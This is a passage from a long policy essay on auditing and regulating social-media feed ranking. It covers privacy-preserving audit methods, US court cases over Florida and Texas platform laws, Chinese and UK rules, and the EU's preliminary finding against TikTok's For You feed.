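Imana and colleagues show that adding privacy protection increases the number of people a test needs about fourfold in typical settings, and never more than 6.34-fold. For two groups, 100 possible scores, α = 0.2 and 95% confidence, the test needs 450 people per group without privacy protection and 1,879 with it.

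The factor of four arises because the proof divides the permitted error equally between chance in the sample and noise, and halving the error allowed for the sample quadruples the sample size needed. That increase is reasonable for the strongest privacy the proof covers, an ε just above 0.1 in this example. With ε = 0.5 there is less noise, so an auditor could allow most of the permitted error for the sample. By the same method, about 810 people per group would then be enough, less than twice the original 450.

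Testing for smaller gaps increases the number of people needed more than protecting privacy does. If α falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the formulas require 16 times as many people, or about 30,000 per group with privacy and 7,200 without. The formulas give cautious guarantees, and an ordinary significance test would easily detect the 10-point gap in the table with 2,000 people per group.

The choice of score bands also affects whether a system passes. Suppose women's scores are spread evenly from 1 to 50 and men's from 51 to 100. Each score then contains 2% of one group and none of the other, so the system passes at α = 0.2 even though every man outscores every woman. Auditors can avoid this problem by comparing the share of each group above a given score, as Imana and colleagues do for continuous scores. Adding up 50 noisy counts at ε = 0.5 would typically introduce an error of about 20 people,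 or 1% of a group of 1,879.

Their results are theoretical and cover one measure of fairness in job advertisements. The researchers left a full implementation to future work, and no platform is known to have built one. Companies do use the underlying technique, differential privacy. According to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, Apple used it to check the fairness of digital identity cards in its Wallet app, though that work did not involve ranking.

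The query would also miss other decisions that matter to authors, because a platform may demote a post after calculating its relevance score, or never select the post as a candidate. An auditor would also need the final score, and would have to vary the author instead of the audience. For example, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that X's 2025 code passed an author's paid verification status to the ranking model, but they couldn't tell whether this raised or lowered scores. With a suitable interface, an auditor could test this by submitting the same post twice and changing only that status.

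### One query, several platforms

In principle, an auditor could send the same advertisement and the same lists to several platforms, but the scores would be on different scales, so 0.30 might be high on one platform and low on another. Each platform could instead rank the advertisement among the same 100 reference posts for each person, then return a noisy count of how often it reached the top ten. If the advertisement reached the top ten for 30% of men and 20% of women on one platform, and for 26% and 25% on another, the auditor could compare a gap of 10 percentage points with a gap of 1.

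Ana may use all three platforms in a test, so separate privacy budgets can add up. With an ε of 0.5 on each, the total is 1.5, and someone who combined the answers could go from even odds to as much as 82% sure of something about her. To prevent this, the auditor or a regulator would have to divide one budget among the platforms, which would add more noise to each platform's answers.

Matching people to accounts is harder. Advertisers already upload lists of emails and phone numbers for platforms to match, but some people's details don't match their accounts. Imana and colleagues found in earlier work that this can distort an audit, and they suggest collecting usernames from volunteers. Usernames fix missed matches but don't help when a volunteer has no account. If 70% of volunteers use one platform, 50% a second and 40% a third, and these choices are unrelated, only 14% use all three. To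 get 1,879 people per group on every platform, the auditor would have to recruit about 13,400 per group. Using different volunteers for each platform would require less recruiting, but a difference in results between platforms could then come from differences between the volunteers.

If an auditor uploads separate lists for two ethnic groups, the platform may learn who belongs to which group. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because it only limits what the auditor learns from the platform's answers. Imana and colleagues mention earlier work by Segal and others that used secure computation to hide an auditor's data from a model's owner. Without secure computation, volunteers should at least know that the platform will see the lists.

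### Sending the code to the data

Under remote execution, the auditor writes the analysis and the platform runs it on its own servers. The main trial of this approach came from the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments and companies formed after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. The coalition set up an Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software. Microsoft pledged $500,000, according to OpenMined.

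Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe how researchers tested the recommendation system of Dailymotion, a French video site. Dailymotion loaded a secure server with data on its videos and on how strongly its system recommended them. The researchers wrote their code using mock data from Dailymotion, then submitted it with an explanation of what it would do. Dailymotion reviewed the code and let it run. The researchers found that the site did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

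LinkedIn also took part. Its data recorded the top-ranked post in each of about 70 million sessions, according to OpenDP, whose software added the noise. LinkedIn set the privacy budgets. *OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website, reports that four outside researchers had used the system by the end of the first phase in November 2023.

In the pilot's one comparison between platforms, the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of recommendations, while LinkedIn spread attention more evenly, according to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*. This doesn't show that LinkedIn ranks more fairly. People visit LinkedIn partly for news of their own colleagues, which interests few others, whereas millions may want to watch the same football clip. The LinkedIn records also covered only the top post, so they can't show what LinkedIn ranked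 second or left out.

The pilot showed that outsiders can get useful answers from two companies' private logs without copying the logs. It has grown slowly, and the Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025) still described a global research network as something for future phases.

Remote execution also leaves the platform in control. Beers and Toner describe deployments in which the company could refuse any question, and suggest that legislation could require it to accept important ones. The platform could also choose such a small privacy budget that the answers are useless. At ε = 0.01, the noise in each count averages 100, which would make a comparison of a few hundred posts unreliable. A regulator could prevent both problems by approving the question and the budget together, much as it already vets researchers who want non-public data.

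A secure research environment, by contrast, lets approved researchers see the records, in a guarded building or through a locked-down computer system. OpenMined complains that researchers may have to travel, take on legal liability and finish before the data disappears, which makes it hard to repeat a study. OpenMined offers an alternative, so it has a reason to stress these drawbacks. But researchers who can look at individual records may notice mistakes that their code would miss, such as a log that counts every view twice. Facebook once accidentally gave outside researchers faulty data, which undermined studies based on it.

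Secure enclaves combine some features of both. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that hides its contents from the computer's owner and can certify which code it ran. OpenMined tested one with the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, in a rehearsal that used an old public model, GPT-2, and a public set of biology questions. The enclave hid the institute's questions from Anthropic and the model from the institute. The evaluation took less than two hours. On a social network, an enclave could let auditors test a ranking model with posts that the company had never seen.

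### Proving a ranking without revealing the model

A platform could prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular ranking. It would start with a commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, but the platform can't later pass off a different model as the one it committed to.

The company then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a checker confirm that a calculation is correct without seeing its secret inputs. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) explains how this works for sorting. Suppose three posts score 5, 2 and 3, and the platform sorts the scores as 5, 3, 2. The checker has to confirm that the sorted list contains the same numbers as the original and that they are in order.

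For the first check, the checker picks a random number, say 10, subtracts each score from it and multiplies the results. The original list gives 5 × 8 × 7 = 280, and the sorted list gives 5 × 7 × 8 = 280. If the platform had changed the 3 to a 4, the sorted list would give 5 × 6 × 8 = 240. Two different lists can give the same product by chance, but for 500 posts this happens with at most 500 values of the random number, and in a real proof the checker picks from an enormous range. The second check is that no score is higher than the one before it. In a real proof, both checks run on hidden scores.

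Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, used such proofs to test whether a recommender system ranked an item lower than its model implied. Their method compares the item's score with the scores of randomly chosen items to find its true position. They tried it on a small model trained on 6,040 people's film ratings. Locating an item to within 5 percentage points took 600 samples and $0.42 of computing, while 1 point took 14,979 samples and $10.59. Testing the effect of changing the model's inputs cost $8,456, because it meant proving the model's training twice.

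Large feeds use much bigger models, but proofs are becoming more practical. *ZKTorch* (2025) can use a single server to prove the outputs of every model in a standard benchmark for smaller devices, and it has also handled a language model with seven billion parameters. Daniel Kang, who worked on the 2024 experiments, demonstrated a proof for Twitter's recommendation algorithm in 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Twitter's weights were secret, so he demonstrated a method but couldn't show what the live model did.

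A platform could record a commitment for each feed, and the auditor could later choose 300 at random and demand proofs for those, so the platform wouldn't have to prove every feed. If the platform had used a different model for 1% of feeds, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one.

However, a valid proof doesn't show that the inputs were right. If a platform wrongly labels the cancer charity's leaflet as near-nudity, the proof will still confirm that the drop in its score from 0.30 to 0.15 was calculated correctly. A post that never became a candidate won't be in the list. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their method reveals the model's general design, though not its weights, and doesn't protect against manipulated training data.

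### Is the tested system the one people use?

Each method leaves the auditor to take something on trust.

| Method | What the auditor gets | What the auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy query | Counts of scores in each group | The platform scored people with its live model |
| Remote execution | Results from the auditor's own code | The platform loaded complete, genuine logs |
| Secure research environment | The records themselves | The platform left nothing out |
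| Zero-knowledge proof | Proof that a committed model produced the order | The platform used genuine inputs, and that model serves the public |

Imana and colleagues explicitly assume that the platform runs its production algorithm and reports the results honestly. They argue that legal penalties and the risk of embarrassment make this reasonable, and cite the severe consequences Volkswagen faced for breaking emissions rules. But the example also supports the opposite view, because Volkswagen's cars detected official tests and cut their emissions during them, and this went undetected for years until researchers measured emissions on the road. With a special interface for auditors, a platform would likewise know exactly when it was being tested.

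Published code alone isn't enough to test a platform. Bekavac and Mayer traced X's finished feed back through the 615,000 lines of code that X had released by September 2025. They found 13 points where running code depended on something missing from the release, such as a model or a list. All 30 ranking weights had a default value of zero, so the live service must have been using other values. The release also contained 36 references to missing settings in old code that no longer affected the feed. X has since published weights in newer code, which Bekavac and Mayer didn't examine, but outsiders still can't confirm that this code matches the live service.

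There may not be a single live system for a test to match, because platforms constantly run experiments that give some users different settings. An auditor who tests only the main version could miss a serious fault that affects a tenth of users. A platform should record which version produced each feed, and the auditor should sample versions in proportion to the number of people who get them.

The auditor also needs test data that the platform hasn't seen. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can pass a test on data its maker knew beforehand and still perform badly on new data, even when cryptography guarantees that the model hasn't changed.

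In the closest equivalent of a road test, volunteers would save copies of their feeds without telling the platform. The auditor would later choose 300 of these and ask the platform to reproduce each one from its logged inputs and the version of its ranking system used at the time. A failure would mean that the logs were incomplete or a different system had produced the feed. The platform would need to save the output of any language model that labels posts, because running the model again might give a different label, as Bekavac and Mayer point out about X's use of its Grok model.

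Such a test would itself reduce users' privacy, because the platform would have to keep everyone's detailed ranking records for several weeks. If it kept only the volunteers' records, it would know whose feeds the auditor might check.

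## Can a state require fair procedure without dictating speech?

Platforms rarely volunteer to open their logs or let an outsider overrule them, so most of these safeguards require a law. In the United States, such a law faces two constitutional difficulties. The right to due process applies only against the government, and the First Amendment protects companies' speech from the government, which may include their decisions about which posts come first.

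### Why would a private company owe anyone due process?

One possible ground for requiring fair procedure is contract. A platform that publishes rules and accepts people's posts, data or subscription fees has arguably promised to follow those rules. Mekić won partly on this ground in Amsterdam, as did Vandendriessche in Ghent. But platforms write their own contracts, and a company promises very little if its terms let it rank posts however it likes.

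*Even Under Kind Masters* (Bergmayer, 2018), a paper from Public Knowledge, an American group that campaigns on communications policy, argues instead from power and dependence. It holds that the case for fair procedure rests on how badly a decision can hurt someone, whether or not an official made it. It gives the examples of a reporter who needs Twitter for work and a film-maker who lives on income from YouTube. A student expelled from a private university loses as much as one expelled from a public university, and an insurer that refuses to pay for an operation does far more harm than a council that refuses a picnic permit.

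Some scholars would go further and apply the Constitution to companies directly. They rely on *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), in which the Supreme Court held that a court acts for the state when it enforces a racist agreement between private homeowners. Every company depends on courts and contracts, so the state is arguably involved in every private decision. Bergmayer considers this impractical. If the First Amendment bound Facebook as it binds a city, Facebook would have to carry lawful hate speech and pornography. Bergmayer would use constitutional due process only as a model for duties that lawmakers or regulators impose.

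These duties would apply only to dominant platforms. To define dominance, Bergmayer borrows from the Federal Communications Commission, which decided in 1980 to regulate telephone carriers more strictly if they had market power. The commission considered the number and size of a carrier's rivals, how easily new ones could enter, whether customers had substitutes, and whether the carrier controlled a bottleneck. Bergmayer adds social and political importance, which might make Twitter count as dominant. The first user to complain about a platform would need a ruling that it was dominant, and later users could rely on that ruling.

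Under the proposal, a dominant platform would owe its users specific notice of the alleged violation, a chance to argue and present evidence, including witnesses, and a decision by an independent tribunal. An arbitrator whom the platform pays and may hire again would not count as independent. The platform could immediately suspend someone who was harming other users, but it should warn an app developer who had only broken a technical guideline. The proposal covers delisting and other restrictions aimed at one user, so it would help the cancer charity whose leaflet a platform demoted, but not authors who lost reach because the platform changed how much weight its ranking gives to replies.

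Even if Bergmayer is right about platforms' power, a critic can object that the tribunal would be deciding what a platform publishes. Newspapers can also make or ruin careers, yet in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made them print replies from candidates they had criticised. The law's defenders argued that few cities still had competing papers, but the Court did not accept that this dominance justified taking the choice away from editors.

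Bergmayer's tribunal would decide only whether a platform had followed its own rules, a narrower job than the Florida law gave the state. But applying a rule against "hateful content" takes judgment, and whoever has the final say on what the rule means partly controls the feed. The objection therefore seems strong against binding outside decisions on vague rules, but it is much weaker against requiring notice, reasons and a second look by the platform itself, because the company keeps the final decision.

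### What Florida and Texas tried to require

In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws that combined procedural duties with rules about what content platforms must carry. NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), two trade groups whose members include large platforms, sued both states.

Florida's law, Senate Bill 7072, had at least eight provisions that affected ranking or its procedure. In 2022, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, judged which of them were likely to be constitutional. The Supreme Court later vacated that ruling, but the ruling is still a useful guide to where judges might draw the line.

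| What the Florida law required | Eleventh Circuit's view in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Publish the standards for moderation | Constitutional |
| Tell users when the rules change | Constitutional |
| Tell users how many people saw their posts | Constitutional |
| Change the rules no more than once every 30 days | Unconstitutional |
| Apply the standards consistently | Unconstitutional |
| Explain each removal or shadow ban to the user | Unconstitutional |
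| Let users opt out of ranking | Unconstitutional |
| Keep ranking algorithms away from posts by or about political candidates | Unconstitutional |

Several of the duties that failed have close relatives in the DSA, including its statements of reasons and non-profiled feeds.

Texas's House Bill 20 forbids platforms with at least 50 million monthly users in the United States from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. According to FIRE's *Moody v. NetChoice*, these platforms must also offer an appeal when they remove a post and respond to complaints within 14 business days. The law's procedural rules therefore deal with removal, while Florida's duty to explain also covered shadow bans.

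The two appeals courts disagreed about how much explaining decisions would burden platforms. The Eleventh Circuit thought a duty to explain millions of decisions a day would probably discourage platforms from moderating at all. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, replied that platforms already handled complaints and appeals and needed only to "scale up" the process.

The laws differed enough to account for some of this disagreement. Florida demanded a "thorough" rationale for each decision and allowed damages of up to $100,000 per claim. A platform that demoted ten million posts a day would need more than 200,000 people working eight-hour days to spend ten minutes explaining each demotion. Even if only one explanation in a million fell short, ten users a day could sue for a total of up to $1 million. Texas set no comparable damages. A law that required a short automatic notice and set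 a modest penalty for systematic failure would have been much easier to defend than Florida's.

### Is a ranked feed speech?

In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court vacated both rulings. The trade groups had challenged each law as a whole, so they had to show that its unconstitutional applications were substantial in number compared with its legitimate ones. Neither appeals court had worked out what the laws covered. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the justices wondered whether the Texas law applied to Etsy, Uber and Gmail.

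The majority also explained how the First Amendment applies to feeds such as Facebook's. It relied partly on a 1995 case about a Boston parade, in which the Court held that organisers could turn away a group whose message they didn't want, even though they admitted almost everyone else. A platform that carries nearly all posts but demotes a few under its published standards makes a similar choice. Texas wanted to correct the balance of viewpoints on large platforms, and the Court held that a state may not interfere with private speech for that purpose.

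The Court left open how to treat feeds whose algorithms respond "solely to how users act online" and ignore content standards. Justice Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that technology might weaken the link between a ranking and anyone's right to express ideas.

American law almost reverses the approach of the DSA, which gives authors procedural rights over moderation but not over curation. Demoting a post under a rule is the clearest example of protected expression, while ranking posts by predicted clicks may get less protection. American states therefore have the least power to change the decisions for which authors have the best claim to a hearing.

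Most large feeds, including X's, mix learned predictions with weights and penalties that staff choose. Florida argued that algorithms, not people, decide what users see. In its *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida rejected this argument because people write the standards and build the algorithms that apply them. Judge Robert Hinkle held that the First Amendment covers mixed feeds too. But he added that a platform that mainly shows people whatever keeps them engaged "might well be subject to significant regulation" that would be unlawful elsewhere.

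### When can a state compel disclosure?

Courts apply an easier test to a law that makes a platform disclose facts than to one that makes it change its feed. The easier test comes from *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and the Supreme Court let the state require such advertisements to mention that clients might still owe court costs. Under this test, a state can make a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services, unless the requirement is unjustified or unduly burdensome.

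*Moody* may not have settled that this lenient test applies to platforms, although Protect Democracy's *NetChoice explained* concludes that it probably did. In September 2024, two months after *Moody*, the federal appeals court for California ruled for X against a state law that made platforms report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The judges applied a much stricter test because they didn't consider a company's view of what counts as hate speech an uncontroversial fact about a product.

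The following table predicts how three duties would fare. The wording of each duty probably matters more than its type.

| Duty | Version likely to survive | Version likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Published ranking policy | List the main inputs and the kinds of post that the platform demotes | Justify the platform's definition of hate speech |
| Notice of demotion | Send a short automatic notice with the post, the rule and the date | Write a thorough rationale for each post, with large damages for any lapse |
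| Audit | Count how many demoted authors received a notice | Judge whether the feed gives each party enough space |

A ranking policy is one document, so publishing it takes little work no matter how many posts a platform demotes. Even the Eleventh Circuit, which ruled against most of the Florida law, accepted the duties to publish standards and announce changes. A state would face legal problems if it made companies take positions on contested subjects.

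The dispute over notices is about the burden on platforms, and there is now better evidence on this than the courts had in 2022. Platforms file millions of statements of reasons a day with the EU's database, which makes it hard to argue that notice at scale is impossible. But most of those statements consist of fixed answers, so they don't show that "thorough" explanations would be manageable.

An audit fits the *Zauderer* test least well, because that case concerned what a business tells its customers, while an auditor examines its records. Counting missing notices is factual enough, but an auditor might also read the staff's arguments about how to treat an election story, which few people would accept at a newspaper. A state could reduce the risk by having auditors check whether the platform kept its published promises, not whether those promises were wise.

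### Where the American cases stand

Goldman (2024) correctly predicted that these cases would probably take years to resolve. In June 2026, Judge Hinkle refused to decide the Florida case without a trial. Atkins (2026), in *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial*, reported that it would be tried without a jury in September. As of June, both sides were still following the parts of the original injunction that the Eleventh Circuit had approved, so the duty to explain decisions remained blocked.

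Hinkle's order raises doubts about consistency, one of the basic rules of fair procedure. Florida's law requires platforms to apply their standards consistently, a requirement much like Leventhal's first rule. Hinkle wrote that consistency is "often in the eye of the beholder", and that a company shouldn't face severe penalties because a jury later thinks it treated two posts differently. A platform can aim for consistency, and an auditor can measure it across thousands of posts, but it is a poor basis for punishing a single decision.

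The provision on candidates has a different fault. It forbids platforms to use algorithms that place candidates' posts above or below others or make them more or less prominent. Hinkle pointed out that platforms can't comply, since every post in a feed is above or below another. Florida replied that it meant chronological order, but the law doesn't say so. Legislators who want to restrict ranking have to name a baseline, as researchers do when they calculate an amplification ratio.

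The Texas case is further behind. In November 2024, the Fifth Circuit sent it back to the trial court to find out how platforms' algorithms and human reviewers work, and whether the duty to explain burdens each kind of service, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton*. CCIA (2025) announced that the plaintiffs had filed a new complaint in August 2025, when enforcement was on hold. The case was still open in November 2025.

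In February 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection and competition law, opened an inquiry into what it called tech censorship. It invited complaints from people whom platforms had banned, shadow banned or demonetised, and criticised confusing procedures that sometimes left users with no appeal. Such an inquiry collects evidence but doesn't itself give anyone a right to notice.

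### Two other systems

The UK's Online Safety Act lets users complain about demotion, but on narrow grounds. As Iptegrity explained in October 2024, they can complain if moderation technology makes their content "less likely to be encountered by other users" and the platform used that technology in breach of its own terms. The Act lacks the DSA's procedural safeguards.

The second condition could be a serious obstacle for a British cancer charity that complains that software mistook its leaflet for near-nudity. The platform could answer that it used software to find nudity, as its terms say it does, and that an honest mistake isn't a breach. The charity would also have to discover the demotion for itself. Under the DSA, it would need to show only that the rule doesn't cover the leaflet.

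China's rules look far more generous to users on paper. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued regulations on recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022. Companies must tell users clearly that they use such algorithms and publish the algorithms' basic principles, purposes and main workings. They must offer either an option that doesn't rely on personal characteristics or a way to switch recommendations off, and they must let users delete the tags that describe them. If an algorithm significantly affects someone's rights or interests, the company must explain it. Companies must also provide a channel for appeals, with a published process and time limits.

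China's regulations on recommendation algorithms let users delete the tags used to target them. For someone who wants to stop seeing betting videos, deleting a "gambling" tag might be more practical help than anything the DSA expressly requires. But the same regulations tell companies to uphold "mainstream values", spread "positive energy", and show approved content in prominent places such as home pages and lists of popular searches. Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also file details of their algorithms with the state.

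A platform in China might demote a post about a factory strike because it conflicts with those values. The platform could notify the author promptly, cite the published rule and have a careful, courteous reviewer hear an appeal. The reviewer would correctly uphold the demotion under that rule. Every step might satisfy Leventhal's rule of consistency, but the author would still have no way to reach the public.

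The Chinese state controlled online content long before 2022, so its regulations aren't evidence that user rights lead to censorship. They do show that the two can coexist. Notice and appeals help to apply whatever rule exists, so they protect a strike organiser only if the rule does. The filing duty is more worrying in itself, because a description of how a company promotes and suppresses subjects is as useful to a censor as to an auditor.

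### Are procedural duties neutral between viewpoints?

A simple test is to imagine two platforms, one that demotes socialists and one that demotes nationalists. Both can comply equally well with a duty to publish their policies and notify the people affected, but neither could comply with a duty to favour mainstream values without changing what it promotes. By this test, requirements for publication, notice and an internal appeal are neutral, and the Chinese rules on content are not.

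The Eleventh Circuit applied a similar idea in October 2026 when it allowed Florida to enforce a different law, which bans social media accounts for children under 14. White (2026) reports in *Florida wins key ruling allowing it to enforce a law* that the court found the law probably content-neutral. It covers platforms that combine algorithms with addictive features, whatever people post there. According to MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026), the judges thought the law was as likely to affect Truth Social, Donald Trump's network, as Instagram.

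Neutral wording doesn't guarantee neutral motives or enforcement. Hinkle found that the Florida governor's signing statement and many legislators' remarks showed "rather clearly" that Senate Bill 7072 was meant to curb platforms' supposed liberal bias. Suppose two platforms each fail to notify 5% of demoted authors, and an attorney general sues only the one whose owner opposes the governor. The company will see the suit as pressure to drop that opposition rather than to fix its notices. The FTC's inquiry carries some of the same risk. The agency is right to complain about missing appeals, but it has already called moderation censorship, so it is badly placed to judge moderation evenly.

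Officials can also present a duty on platforms as a choice for users. In May 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, announced a rule that would make platforms let people choose outside moderators instead of the company's. Techdirt's *Moody v. NetChoice* called the rule an attempt to control moderation and said it contradicts the Supreme Court's ruling. This criticism is stronger than it would be against a duty of notice, because the rule would make a company give up the choice of what its feed contains, while a duty of notice would only make it report that choice.

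A procedural duty can change what people see even when it is enforced evenly. If each demotion costs a platform two cents in notices and reviews, and leaving a post alone costs nothing, a platform that makes ten million demotions a day could save $200,000 daily by stopping them. Borderline posts would then rank higher without any official asking for it. The DSA partly offsets this by letting people who reported a post complain when the platform leaves it up, so leaving a post alone can also cost money.

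Lawmakers can limit these dangers in how they write and enforce the duty. They can give companies time to fix a fault before any fine, and tie penalties to the overall failure rate instead of to a single post. An independent regulator could test every large platform each year with a random sample of the same size, and publish all the results. An official who wanted to punish one company for its politics would then have to explain why others with the same failure rate were not punished.

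## Can fair procedure prevent harm from recommendations?

A platform could publish its ranking rules, notify every author it demotes and decide every appeal correctly, and still show a lonely teenager hundreds of sad videos a day. Most procedural safeguards apply to one decision about one post or account. Harm can also build up over a long series of recommendations, none of which is wrong by itself.

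### The case against TikTok

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's For You feed breaks the DSA by leading people into "rabbit holes". According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind the feed recommends. When the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, this repetition can damage mental health, especially among minors and vulnerable adults.

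The Commission says TikTok failed to assess this risk properly or take effective measures against it. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that TikTok tries to vary the feed, a technique it calls dispersion, but that officials consider this ineffective. They told journalists that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which quotes the Commission's press release, attributes this to the algorithm putting viewing time ahead of people's requests to see less of something.

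Investigators, helped by specialists in mental health and system design, obtained internal documents and studied about 20,000 videos. The investigators are keeping their methods secret so that platforms can't game the tests. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" (AsiaOne, *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects*, 2026). Neither side's public statements show how many people fall into rabbit holes or how much this harms them.

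The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time to recommend videos, make its controls easier to use, and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok can now examine the evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators. Unless TikTok ends the case with binding commitments, the Commission must then decide whether TikTok broke the law, what it has to change, and whether to fine it.

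### Why no appeal would have caught it

The investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and allowed by TikTok's rules, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" trend. The creators had nothing to appeal, since the feed was giving them more views. A viewer could report a video and complain when TikTok left it up, but a careful reviewer would correctly decide that it broke no rule.

A system can accurately predict what people will watch and still build a feed they never asked for. As a simplified example, suppose 5 of the 100 videos someone sees on the first day are about dieting. Each day, this person watches the dieting videos for twice as long as the others, and the system divides the next day's feed in proportion to viewing time. There will be about 10 dieting videos on the second day, 30 on the fourth and 77 on the seventh. If one tap on "not interested" halved the ratio of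 dieting videos to others, another day of the same viewing would double it again.

Removing every video that breaks a platform's rules might barely change the overall pattern of a user's feed. Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York State, died by suicide in February 2022. According to a senators' letter published by the Office of Senator Blackburn, TikTok reportedly reviewed the 7,563 videos Nasca had viewed in the previous two weeks and found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles. Tubefilter's *Senators question TikTok over algorithm experiment* reports that about 10% of the videos apparently broke TikTok's rules. Even if all of those were among the sad videos, removing them would have left about 4,765 sad videos, or 70% of the rest. The viewing record can't establish why Nasca died.

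### Rawls on fair procedures and fair results

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished procedures by whether their results can be judged by a standard independent of the procedure. Gambling is an example of pure procedural justice. If people freely make fair bets, the final division of the money is fair, however lopsided, because no independent standard determines who ought to have won. A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. It should convict only the guilty, but it can convict an innocent person even if everyone follows the procedure correctly.

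Competition between harmless posts is close to the gambling case. Nobody can say which of two good cookery videos deserves third place, so if a platform applies reasonable published criteria evenly, the author in fourth place has little to complain about. A secret bonus for the rival would give that author grounds for complaint, because Rawls requires people to actually carry out the fair procedure. Demotion under a policy is more like a trial, because there is a correct answer to whether a breast cancer leaflet falls under a nudity rule.

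Whether a feed harms viewers can be judged separately from whether its procedure was fair. If a feed makes someone ill, that result isn't acceptable just because every video passed review.

A defender of TikTok could reply that the viewer chose to watch each video, so the feed is fair just as the outcome of free bets is fair. TikTok's emphasis on user control fits this defence. But gamblers know when they are placing a bet, while someone who lingers on a frightening video may not realise that this counts as a request for more. If the Commission is right, the feed also gives viewing time more weight than an explicit request for less, and so would not qualify even as pure procedural justice. The defence would be much stronger for an adult who had working controls and kept choosing sad videos, perhaps because they were comforting.

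Treating ranking as imperfect procedural justice creates a different problem, because someone has to set the standard for results. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* (Eder, 2024) compares setting this standard with setting limits on carbon dioxide. Regulators can measure a factory's emissions, but there is no agreed unit for the harm a feed does to society, and a government that sets limits on public discussion gains power over it. Eder therefore proposes that the Commission run a repeated process in which civil society groups gradually develop the standards.

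The Commission's demands of TikTok partly avoid this problem because they concern which signals the feed uses and how well its controls work, and don't set a quota for sad videos. A ban on using viewing time would still be a substantial intervention. It might make the feed worse for people who never tap "like", and a system that relied on likes could also produce rabbit holes.

### Cases or systems?

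No single decision was at fault in the TikTok case, so it supports a broader criticism of individual remedies. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) argues that lawmakers wrongly picture moderation as a court that hears one speech case after another. They then give users more and more rights to contest single decisions, which produces "accountability theatre". Companies make the more important choices earlier, when they design a feed or decide which kinds of mistake to tolerate.

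In an interview with Hendrix (2022) on *The Sunday Show*, Douek gives the example of Facebook's ban on mask advertisements early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Enforcement also caught volunteers who were making masks. A looser filter would have spared more volunteers but let through more advertisements for counterfeit masks. An appeal might help one volunteer, but it wouldn't settle how strict the filter should be.

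Douek also saw no evidence that giving users more information and time would make decisions more accurate. Fiala and Husovec's laboratory game provides some evidence that outside review can improve accuracy, although the reviewers' decisions were binding and complainants risked a fee. More accurate decisions would not help much with a rabbit hole, where there may be no inaccurate decision to correct.

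In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, Klonick (2023) agrees that individual remedies often come too late and do little to change the system. But Klonick denies that earlier scholars overlooked the system, and argues that individual cases are part of it, so understanding how a platform moderates requires knowing what happens in particular cases. Klonick also worries that presenting individual and systemic approaches as alternatives could undo protections that users have only recently won.

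Individual cases can also bring out information that a company lacks or keeps to itself. *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, an economic analysis of courts, explains that appeals use what the parties know about mistakes. A parent, for example, may notice that a child's feed has changed. Lawsuits can uncover more. Fortune (2026) reports that TikTok handed over the document about Nasca's account in litigation. It showed that the company had switched off a safeguard against harmful echo chambers for a control group of 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, including Nasca.

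Averages can hide a small group of users whose feeds are mostly sad videos. Suppose sad videos make up 70% of the feeds of 1,000 users and 2% of the feeds of the other 999,000. The average across all million users is 2.07%, almost the same as if sad videos made up 2% of everyone's feed. A complaint from one of the thousand could prompt someone to look for the rest.

Klonick is right that a system needs individual cases, but Douek's criticism still applies if a platform only decides whether each complaint is justified. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong?* proposes a more useful kind of appeal, in which reviewers examine how well an automated tool performs overall and how it could improve. Under this process, if 40 parents complained in one month that dieting videos had filled their children's feeds, the platform would have to test the feed, even if no video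 broke a rule.

### Assess, mitigate, document

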